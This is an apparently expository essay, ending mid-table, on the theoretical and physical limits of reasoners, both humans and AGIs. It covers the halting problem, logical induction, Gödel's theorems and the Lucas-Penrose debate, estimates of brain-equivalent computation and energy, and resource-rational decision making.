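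The forecaster could succeed by keeping the card in his pocket. The halting argument closes this escape by letting the contrary agent work out the forecast for itself. Suppose there were a program, Forecast, that could take any program and any input and always correctly determine whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

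1. It runs Forecast to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it runs forever if Forecast answers that it will stop, and it stops if Forecast answers that it will run forever. Forecast is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

The argument holds however fast the computer is and however much memory it has. It does assume that a reasoner can do only what some program can do, and people have speculated about *hypercomputers* that could do more. A hypercomputer might solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. But someone could build a contrary hypercomputer with the same powers, so no hypercomputer could predict every hypercomputer of its own kind.

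An agent's choices can often be predicted despite this limit. If Maya has one minute to decide, a forecaster with a very fast simulation of her could run it in thirty seconds and keep the result to himself. Most agents also don't try to defy predictions, and someone who predicts that she will go to work tomorrow usually goes. But no agent can have a method that always correctly predicts its own choices before it makes them if it can also read the prediction and do the opposite. This applies to people and AGIs for the same reason.

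A predictor can announce an accurate probability even when the announcement affects what happens. Suppose the chance that Maya orders tea falls smoothly from 100 per cent to zero as the announced probability of tea rises from zero to 100 per cent. Then at some point in between, the announced probability equals the actual chance.

### Consistency with "all" and "some"

Truth tables work for beliefs built with "and", "or" and "not". People also have beliefs about all or some members of a group, and the standard system for reasoning about these is *first-order logic*. For such beliefs, even a table with 2ⁿ rows may not be available. Suppose someone believes that everybody is younger than somebody, that nobody is younger than herself, and that if one person is younger than a second and the second is younger than a third, then the first is younger than the third. These beliefs can all be true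 together only if there are infinitely many people, so no finite list of cases would confirm that they are consistent.

In 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no method can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is *valid*, meaning true in every possible situation. Given any program, a logician can write a statement that describes the program's steps and is valid if and only if the program eventually stops. A general test of validity would therefore solve the halting problem.

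A reasoner can still confirm that a valid statement is valid by going through all possible proofs in order of length, since a proof will eventually turn up. In the same way, if an agent's first-order beliefs are inconsistent, a search will eventually find a contradiction. If they are consistent, the search may never end, and the agent may have no way of knowing that it never will. An immortal reasoner that had searched for a billion years without finding a contradiction might still find one the next day. For some restricted kinds of belief, there is a method that always gives an answer. These include beliefs that mention only properties of single things, such as "all whales are mammals", and no relations between them.

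### Betting on unproved statements

Philosophers who study knowledge often start from an idealised agent that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. They call this *logical omniscience*. If such an agent knew the axioms of arithmetic, it would also know every theorem that follows from them, including that there are infinitely many primes. No finite agent could store all these consequences one by one, because even "it is raining" has infinitely many, and no program could work out in every case whether one statement follows from others.

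Some philosophers reply that the idealisation describes what an agent could know in principle. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, rejects the assumption behind this reply, that efficiency is only a practical matter once we know something can be computed. Artemov and Kuznets (2012), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, build efficiency into the definition of logical omniscience. Under their definition, an agent is not logically omniscient if, whenever it counts as knowing something, a proof of it can be found in time polynomial in the size of the knowledge claim. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the claim includes the agent's evidence. A student who knows the axioms therefore doesn't automatically know a difficult theorem, because knowing it requires a lot of evidence.

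An agent also needs some attitude to statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory is no help, since coherence requires certainty about every logical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard that a computer program can actually meet. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market:

- A slow theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list each day.
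- The agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in various statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise.
- Traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader follows a fixed strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time.

The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. This is weaker than the old requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent, which an agent would fail if a bookmaker knew a single digit of pi that it didn't.

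The digits of pi show why this leads to good guesses. Suppose the agent always prices the statements "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, for larger and larger *n*. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in each statement would take in 30 cents per share and pay out an average of 10. Her profits would grow without limit, which the standard forbids. The agent must therefore learn to price such statements at about 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to calculate the digits.

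Logical induction values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits what the theorem prover has shown so far. If the prover has shown that two statements can't both be true, for example, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why a simpler market, which pays out on a statement only when the prover proves it, falls short. Its prices would measure how likely a statement was to be proved, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted.

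To set the day's prices, the algorithm takes a growing list of possible traders, caps how much each can lose, and combines their orders. Each trader's orders must change smoothly with the prices, so a trader can't buy heavily at 50 cents and sell heavily at 51. This guarantees that at some prices the combined orders would gain almost nothing, whichever statements turned out to be true. The algorithm searches for such prices and adopts them. Maya's response to her forecaster's announcement was also smooth, which is why he could find an accurate probability.

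#### What the prices settle down to

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement approaches a fixed value. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 indefinitely. They also prove that these final values are coherent, so the values of a statement and its negation add up to $1. A statement's final value is $1 only if the statement is provable, and $0 only if its negation is. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve qualities that people have wanted in such a reasoner, including calibration and trust in its own future judgement, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They designed logical inductors for only two of these, being computable and being impossible for traders to exploit, and the other ten followed.

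A logical inductor can even handle statements about its own prices, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents." If the price is 30 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 70 cents, the statement is false and a share is worth nothing. When the inductor considers a new statement of this type each day, its prices approach 50 cents, where no trader can reliably profit.

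#### What can go wrong on a given day

Coherence in the limit guarantees very little about the agent's prices on any particular day. Each day's price list is finite, and every statement not on the list has a price of 0. The prices of a statement and its negation should add up to $1, but for nearly every statement neither is listed, so both prices are 0 and therefore incoherent.

The listed prices can also be bad. If you replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profits in a million days. The theorems guarantee more about regular patterns. Suppose a program always outputs a single number, and for each input in turn, the agent considers the claims that the output is 0 and that it is 1. The agent will eventually learn to give each new pair of claims prices that add up to about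 $1 or less, even before it can run the program on that input, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes.

The standard also protects the agent only from traders with limited computing power. A trader who could calculate distant digits of pi much faster might win money from it forever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical", because it wastes resources and cannot decide what to think about. Its value is mainly theoretical. It shows that a program can approach coherence without being logically omniscient, and that an agent can reason well by a demanding standard even though its probabilities are incoherent at every finite time.

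### Proving one's own consistency

An agent that can't always find its inconsistencies by searching may also be unable to prove that it has none. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, says that a consistent *formal system* that includes enough basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check.

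The proof is related to the halting argument. Call the system F.

1. Gödel constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G".
2. Suppose F proved G. Since F can check proofs, it would also prove that it had proved G. But G denies this, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.
3. F contains enough arithmetic to carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G".
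4. If F also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

The theorem is less troubling than it may sound, because a proof of F's consistency inside F wouldn't have been reassuring. In classical logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Asking people whether they are honest has a similar drawback, since liars would also say yes. A stronger system can prove that F is consistent, but anyone who doubted F would probably doubt the stronger system too.

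An agent can also have good grounds for confidence without a proof. When a logical inductor uses F's theorems, the probability it assigns to "F is consistent" converges to a value below 1, because F can't prove the statement. That value is also above 0 if F doesn't wrongly prove the opposite. Over time, the inductor becomes nearly certain that F has no proof of a contradiction up to any length it can specify, even one too great for it ever to check all the proofs. Mathematicians are confident about ordinary arithmetic partly for a similar reason, since they have used it for centuries without reaching a contradiction.

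### Whether people escape Gödel's theorem

Gödel's theorem seems to limit every reasoner that works by fixed rules. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that it binds machines but not human minds, and from 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose defended similar arguments. If they were right, an AGI running on a computer could never do everything that a human mathematician can.

The argument starts from the assumption that a mathematician's powers of proof are the same as those of some formal system F. F can't prove its own statement G, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument would apply to any other system that someone proposed in place of F.

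The flaw is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F proves this too. To go beyond F, she needs to know that F is consistent. Because F is assumed to capture her own powers of proof, she would need to know that her own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

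People have a poor record of certifying their own consistency. Frege spent years on *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* without finding anything wrong with its axioms, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction about the collection of all collections that aren't members of themselves. Kornai lists other long-lived mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody noticed the gap until 1890. By 1873 William Shanks had calculated 707 digits of pi, but only the first 527 were right.

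Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they withdraw when they discover them, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove everything. But a programmer can make a machine withdraw contradictions too. The rule that a contradiction implies everything belongs to classical logic, and a machine can be programmed not to draw pointless conclusions, just as people don't. Penrose similarly limits his argument to what mathematicians believe after the most careful reflection, but such reflection doesn't guarantee consistency either. Frege had reflected as carefully as anyone, and his axioms were still inconsistent.

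Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. According to Charlesworth (2016), Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind isn't algorithmic, or there is a particular truth of arithmetic that it can never master, or both. People may therefore have the same limit as machines. Charlesworth points out that even Gödel's version assumes that any formal system that captures human powers of deduction is consistent, which he describes as a strong assumption of human infallibility.

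The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence that does to Lucas what G does to F: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so. But there is a similar sentence for each of us, so this doesn't show that the rest of us have powers Lucas lacks. Likewise, a machine could easily prove the G of some weaker machine, so a person who recognises that one machine's G is true has not shown that she surpasses all machines.

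A reasoner doesn't have to be a fixed formal system, though. F can't prove its own consistency, but an AGI that had so far reasoned like F could accept "F is consistent" based on long experience, as a mathematician might. Either would then have a stronger system, but couldn't prove that system's consistency from within it. Both can keep adding axioms this way, at the risk of accepting a false one.

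Penrose also suggests that the brain uses physical processes that no computer could simulate. If it does, human thinking might not be equivalent to any formal system, consistent or not. But engineers might then learn to build devices that use the same processes. Penrose's limit would apply to digital computers, while humans and artificial agents built in some other way could escape it.

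## Physical limits and the limits of the human brain

Brains and digital computers need energy, take up space and send signals between their parts, as would any device that used Penrose's unknown processes. Physics therefore limits all three kinds of system, but the human brain is far from reaching most of these limits.

### What it costs to erase a bit

A *bit* is a choice between two values, such as 0 and 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. When a computer erases a memory cell by resetting it to 0, the cell no longer shows whether it held 0 or 1 before. But the laws that govern atoms never let two different pasts lead to exactly the same state, so some trace of the old value must remain somewhere. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that if the trace isn't in another part of the computer, it is in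 the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

The minimum energy is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. According to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), that is enough power to rewrite at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or about 78 billion for each neuron.

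Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 loses nothing, because a second change restores the original. An "and" operation, which gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does lose information, because a result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation without losing information, for example by keeping the inputs alongside the result. Such *reversible* computers could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit seems to allow, but they are still experimental.

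Ordinary computers can't reach the limit either, because the jostling of molecules would often flip a switch that used only the minimum energy. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives tens of *kT* per bit as an ambitious but realistic figure for future devices.

### The fastest possible laptop

Energy also limits how quickly anything can change. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass became energy for computing, *E* = *mc*² would give it 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, and its top speed would be

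2 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (3.14 × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Dividing the energy among more processors wouldn't help, because each one would run proportionally slower. Lloyd also calculated that the computer could store about 10³¹ bits, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds that are a thousand times lower for a computer that does many things at once and a billion times lower for one that works step by step. Even these bounds are far too high to constrain a machine built from ordinary materials.

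### How long a signal takes

The speed of light matters much more in practice. A human brain is roughly 15 centimetres across. The time a signal needs to cover that distance is

- 0.15 ÷ 100 = 1.5 milliseconds in the fastest nerve fibres, at 100 metres a second
- 0.15 ÷ (3 × 10⁸) = 0.5 nanoseconds at the speed of light.

Light travels three million times faster than a nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second. Many fibres inside the brain are slower than that, and at 10 metres a second a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross the brain, a distance of about 15 centimetres. Signals in wires typically travel at half the speed of light or more, so they could cross a machine of the same size in about a nanosecond.

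Chip designers already have to work around the speed of light. If a processor runs at three billion cycles a second, light travels only 10 centimetres in each cycle, so parts that work together have to be close together. In a machine that spanned the Earth, a signal would need at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side, which is longer than most signals need to cross a brain. An AGI running on such a machine could still think quickly in any one place, but its distant parts would have to wait for each other or act on their own.

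### The brain as hardware

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. The brain's energy supply keeps the average firing rate much lower. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports that an average of more than about three spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons can therefore fire at the same time.

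The size of the brain is also limited. It makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, so a bigger brain would need a lot more food. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Biologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit the size of a newborn's brain. Heat could limit brain size too. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (2009) examines whether the largest mammalian brains, at around 5 kilograms, are close to the size at which they would overheat. A human brain is less than a third of that size, so it has not reached the limit for mammals. Someone building a computer can install a bigger power supply and a better cooling system.

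### Ten bits a second

People act on information far more slowly than their neurons carry it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. One of their examples is a good typist, who types two words, or about ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

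People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and some estimates for reading and speech are as high as 45. By contrast, the eye's roughly 6 million cone cells can each transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

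*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits a second counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. It counts which key a person presses, for example, but not how hard. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much work the brain does. A goalkeeper's brain does a lot of work to judge the flight of a ball, even if the result is only a choice between diving left and diving right.

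Perhaps the brain also absorbs a lot of information unconsciously. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that edges come only within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, they learned only

log₂(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits.

This is a good reply about the angles of edges, but it doesn't cover how much a child learns unconsciously about faces or balance.

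Nobody knows why people are so slow. Zheng and Meister doubt that unreliable neurons are the cause, since a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second. They attribute much of the slowness to the brain doing one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Brains may work this way because they first evolved to steer a body, which can only be in one place at a time. Having one body would explain why an animal follows one path at a time, but an agent with one body could still compare a thousand paths at once.

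Machines aren't limited to 10 bits a second. A chess program can evaluate many positions in parallel. Some language models write more than 100 words a second, or about 500 bits a second by the same calculation as for the typist. In StarCraft tournaments, programs may play against people only if the programs are slowed to a human rate of play. Every finite agent has some maximum rate, but it need not be 10 bits a second.

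### How much computation would match a brain

If we knew how much computation the brain does, we could compare it directly with a machine. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts to estimate this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He measured computing power in *FLOP*, or floating point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. He considered four ways to make the estimate.

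- *Modelling the brain's parts.* The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Each receives a spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. His estimates for learning and for deciding when neurons fire fit within the same range.
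- *Scaling up from a known task.* A program that classifies images about as well as people do on a standard test needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP a second to classify ten images a second. Suppose a program would have to be 100 times bigger to be fully as good as a person, and that the brain uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of its capacity for this task. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.
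- *Using Landauer's limit.* If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP a second.
- *Measuring communication.* The amount of information that moves around the brain may indicate how much computing it does. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

Each method has weaknesses. Experts disagree about how much detail a model of a neuron needs. Nobody knows what share of the brain classifies images, and the question may not even make sense. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Landauer's limit is not a strict upper bound on the computation needed, because a reversible process could compute a great deal while erasing very little information.

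Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. He stressed that there is no scientific consensus, and that a computer would also need the right software and enough fast memory. He was estimating what would be enough rather than the minimum, and an AGI that worked differently from a brain might need much less.

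### Human limits that physics does not require

No law of physics requires a reasoner to fit inside a skull of fixed size, sleep, die within about a century, exist in only one copy, or learn everything for itself. Current AI systems lack these limits, with some qualifications.

| Human limit | Present AI systems |
|---|---|
| A skull of fixed size | Engineers can add processors or train a bigger model, though a trained model usually stays the same size |
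| Sleep | They can run day and night |
| Death | Anyone who has kept the files can run an old model on new hardware |
| Only one copy | A company can run thousands of identical copies at once |
| No direct transfer of learning | Engineers can copy everything a model has learned, though giving one skill to a differently built model usually takes more training |

Sleep may still do something that other learners need. In people it seems to help store memories, and a machine that learned all the time might also need to take time to reorganise what it had learned. But it wouldn't have to stop working altogether, because one copy could work while another reorganised, much as dolphins sleep with half of the brain at a time.

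The laws of physics prevent any device from making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so if an agent's knowledge consisted of such states, nobody could duplicate it at will. This limit does not apply to present AI systems, because they store their knowledge as ordinary bits, which a machine can read without changing them.

Copying a model also doesn't automatically combine what the copies later learn separately. If one copy learns Basque and another learns chemistry, engineers can't count on averaging the two to produce a model that knows both. Many language models don't permanently learn from their conversations, so their copies have nothing new to combine unless developers train them again.

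### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Some people argue that machines won't go far beyond the brain because it is already close to the most efficient computer possible. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, while the Landauer limit for the same work is 2.37 watts. This would make the brain 79 per cent efficient. A similar preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), shows the calculation:

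6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second × 128 bits × 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 2.37 watts.

The number of operations is the maximum that a particular model allows, and the 128 bits are an assumed precision for each operation; neither was measured in the brain. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations, the limit would be about 0.0004 watts, and the brain would be using almost 8,000 times as much. The 79 per cent is therefore weak evidence, and the work that reports it calls the 2.37-watt limit a rough reference.

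Measurements of neurons suggest a far bigger gap. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, around 17 million times Landauer's limit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) also concludes that the brain uses much more energy than the minimum.

A better argument compares the brain with devices engineers could realistically build. Reliable switches need more than the minimum energy, and signals in ordinary wires use more energy the further they go. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that a modern chip may use about 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them. The brain avoids much of this energy use because its synapses both store and process information. It also saves energy by running slowly. A conventional computer with the brain's size, memory and power supply might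 therefore not do much better.

But this argument assumes that the computer has to do the same amount of work as the brain. A person multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in their head may use billions of neurons and still fail, while a calculator can do it with a small solar cell. Efficient hardware can therefore still do a task in a wasteful way. Human brains didn't evolve to do arithmetic, though, so machines might not save as much energy on recognising faces.

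#### Using more power

A machine could also be less efficient than the brain and make up for it by using more energy. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that present chips can do about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Combining this with Carlsmith's figures gives the power a machine would need to match one brain.

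| If matching the brain takes | The machine needs about |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP a second | 1 watt |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 100 watts |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | 10 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ FLOP a second | 100 megawatts |

Ten kilowatts is 500 times what the brain uses, but at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour it costs only a dollar an hour. The figures leave out the price of the chips and much of the cost of moving data. Energy would be a serious obstacle only near the bottom of the table, where one artificial mind would use as much power as a small city.

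*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) concludes that conventional computers would need a large amount of energy to go far beyond human performance. That is probably true of the total thinking they could do. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. If matching one brain takes 100 watts, all of that power could run 35 billion artificial minds at human speed. If it takes 10 kilowatts, it could run 350 million. In either case, the energy supply would not prevent a single machine from going far beyond a single person.

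*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, argues that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. It assumes that a transistor switches a billion times a second, that a neuron fires at most a hundred times a second, and that a machine needs a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one spike. Some neurons fire faster than that, and the argument leaves out the time needed to fetch data, so the real advantage could be much smaller. Energy wouldn't rule out this speedup. Running a 100-watt mind 10,000 times faster would take a megawatt, but each thought would use the same amount of energy as before.

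### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits. They measure progress in *effective compute*, which counts better software as well as more hardware. For example, a program that does the same job with half the computation doubles effective compute.

| Source of progress | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ times |
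| Better chips | About 10⁶ times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10⁵ times |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | A further 10⁹ times |

The estimate for better chips comes from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. If each FLOP erases about ten bits, a chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times as many as now. Davidson and colleagues expect only about a 200-fold improvement from current chip technology, so most of this gain would need new technology. Reversible computers might be even more efficient.

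The estimates for the number of chips assume that AI could use 100 times its present share of the world's electricity, estimated at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000 times. They cover what is physically possible and deliberately leave out human constraints such as regulation.

The software estimate is much less certain. It starts from 10²⁴ FLOP for everything a person learns in a lifetime, which is Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second over about 30 years. Davidson and colleagues projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much. They then add another factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹² because they consider human learning far from perfect, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The 10¹³ is the midpoint of the resulting range. It depends on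 Carlsmith's uncertain figure, on a projection made well before GPT-6 Astra came out, and on a guess that spans a factor of a hundred million. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and accept that progress could slow down long before reaching any physical limit.

Together, the improvements that use only energy captured on Earth would multiply effective compute by about 10²⁴. How much this would add to an agent's abilities depends on the task. An engineer could test vastly more designs for a bridge. But each statement added to a truth table doubles its number of rows, and 10²⁴ is about 2⁸⁰, so the largest truth table an agent could fill in would grow by only about 80 statements.

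## Human traits that follow from limited resources

Even an agent with far more computing power than a person has to choose how to use it. Some traits that look like quirks of human biology may be sensible ways of making that choice. If so, an AGI with limited resources would have them too, though perhaps to a different degree.

### What three limits explain

Griffiths uses the human limits on time, computation and communication to explain why people learn fast, split problems into parts and build cultures.

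Limited time makes fast learning valuable. Griffiths points out that people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived among tigers. A learner with few examples has to rely on *inductive biases*, which are the factors other than the data that affect its conclusions. For example, a toddler who hears "giraffe" while looking at a single giraffe assumes the word applies to other animals of that shape, not to everything with brown patches.

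Machines can acquire inductive biases through *metalearning*. A program trains on many related tasks, with only a little data for each, and a second process adjusts the program's starting point so that it learns such tasks faster. Griffiths compares the adjustments to evolution and the training on each task to an individual's learning.

The length of a life also affects how much an agent should explore. Someone who has just moved to a town has more reason to try unfamiliar restaurants than someone who is leaving next week, because she will have more chances to use what she learns. We should therefore expect people to explore less as they get older, and childhood may serve partly as a time for exploring.

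Limited computation makes it useful to split problems into parts. No scrambled Rubik's cube needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions follow so little pattern that Griffiths compares them to a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as completing one side first.

Limited communication makes language, teaching and writing useful. A Go player can study games played before she was born, and a scientist can rely on experiments she could never have done alone. Griffiths describes a simple model of how a culture could learn this way. Each person believes one hypothesis, and each member of the next generation picks someone to learn from, favouring people whose hypotheses explained the evidence well. The mix of hypotheses in the population comes to approximate the probabilities that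 an ideal reasoner would assign, although nobody calculates them.

The argument explains why these traits are useful better than it explains why people have them. Griffiths accepts that other animals have the same three limits. A mouse has a shorter life and a smaller brain than a person, and it can't copy its knowledge into another mouse, but mice have no schools. To develop these traits, an agent must also be able to respond to its limits by building a culture.

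#### Which limits a machine shares

A machine can often avoid the limit on time because its developers can collect more data, but this isn't always possible. A program that adapts to individual users has seen very little of a new user's behaviour, and cosmologists have only one universe to observe. In such cases a machine would need good inductive biases for the same reason people do.

Every machine has limited computation, and many problems grow too large for any computer. A truth table, for example, doubles in size with each added variable. Griffiths argues that intermediate goals aren't a necessary part of intelligence, since an agent with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal. That is true of the agent he describes, but no real machine has enough computation to do this for every problem. An AGI planning a new city would have to split the work into parts however fast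 it was, though it might choose parts that make little sense to us. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for.

Limited communication is the easiest of the three limits for a machine to escape, at least when it works with copies of itself. Two systems with different designs can't read each other's internal states directly, so they would need some shared language. Griffiths gives a space probe as an example of a machine with all three limits, because it has to make its own decisions with little power and a slow connection to Earth. An AGI in a data centre would be under much less pressure to develop human-like traits.

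### Counting the cost of thinking

*Resource rationality* means making the best use of limited computation, counting the cost of thinking as well as the quality of the result. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose it as a general way to explain human thinking. Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, and ignores the effort of finding it. A resource-rational agent instead chooses the computation with the highest value of

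(expected utility of the action that the computation leads to) − (cost of the computation).

A shopper who compares all forty jams in a supermarket might find one she likes slightly better than her usual jam, but she would lose half an hour. Buying her usual jam is the better choice when her time is taken into account.

Griffiths thinks this explains why psychologists and computer scientists have such different opinions of people. Psychologists notice how many errors people make by taking shortcuts, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem the same shortcuts let people solve with so little computation.

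An observer who ignores the time and effort that thinking takes can also misunderstand what people want. In *Humans*, Griffiths imagines a superintelligent machine trying to work out people's goals from their behaviour. People haven't found a cure for cancer, but the machine would be wrong to conclude that they aren't interested in one.

#### How many samples to take

Suppose a shopper wants to know how sour a crate of cherries is on average, and tastes some of them to find out. If she tastes *n* cherries, her expected squared error is 1/*n* on some suitable scale. Each tasting also costs her *c* in time. Her total loss is

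1/*n* + *cn*.

Going from *n* cherries to one more reduces the error by about 1/*n*² and costs *c*. She should stop when these are equal, which gives

*n* = 1/√*c*.

- If *c* is 0.01, she should taste 10 cherries. Her total loss is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
- If *c* is 0.000001, she should taste 1,000. Her total loss is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

A machine that needs very few resources for each computation is like the second shopper. It uses a ten-thousandth of the first shopper's resources per sample, takes a hundred times as many samples, and still stops before it knows the exact answer. The machine and the first shopper therefore face the same kind of limit, set at different levels. An observer might say that the first shopper jumps to conclusions and the second is careful, even though both follow the same rule.

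An agent whose samples were free would have no reason to stop, but no physical agent is in that position.

#### The best program for a machine

Working out how long to think also takes time. A chess player could spend all her time deciding which moves to consider. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this problem by comparing whole programs instead of individual thoughts. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the average utility that program *l* achieves when it runs on machine *M* in a set of environments *E*. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program has the highest *V* of all the programs that *M* can run.

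This definition accounts for the time a program spends thinking, because a slow program acts late. A chess program that always found the perfect move but took 10⁵⁰ times too long would lose every game on time. It is also always possible to meet the definition. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of different programs, 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴, so at least one of them must play chess best on that computer, though nobody knows which.

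Russell and Subramanian find the best program in some simple cases, using a mail-sorting machine as their example. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the single method with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. Suppose a quick method reads 90 per cent of addresses correctly in one second, and a slow one reads 96 per cent correctly in three. If accuracy is the measure of quality, the slow method is better only when each second of delay subtracts less than three percentage points.

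| Cost of each second | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 90 − 1 = 89 | 96 − 3 = 93 |
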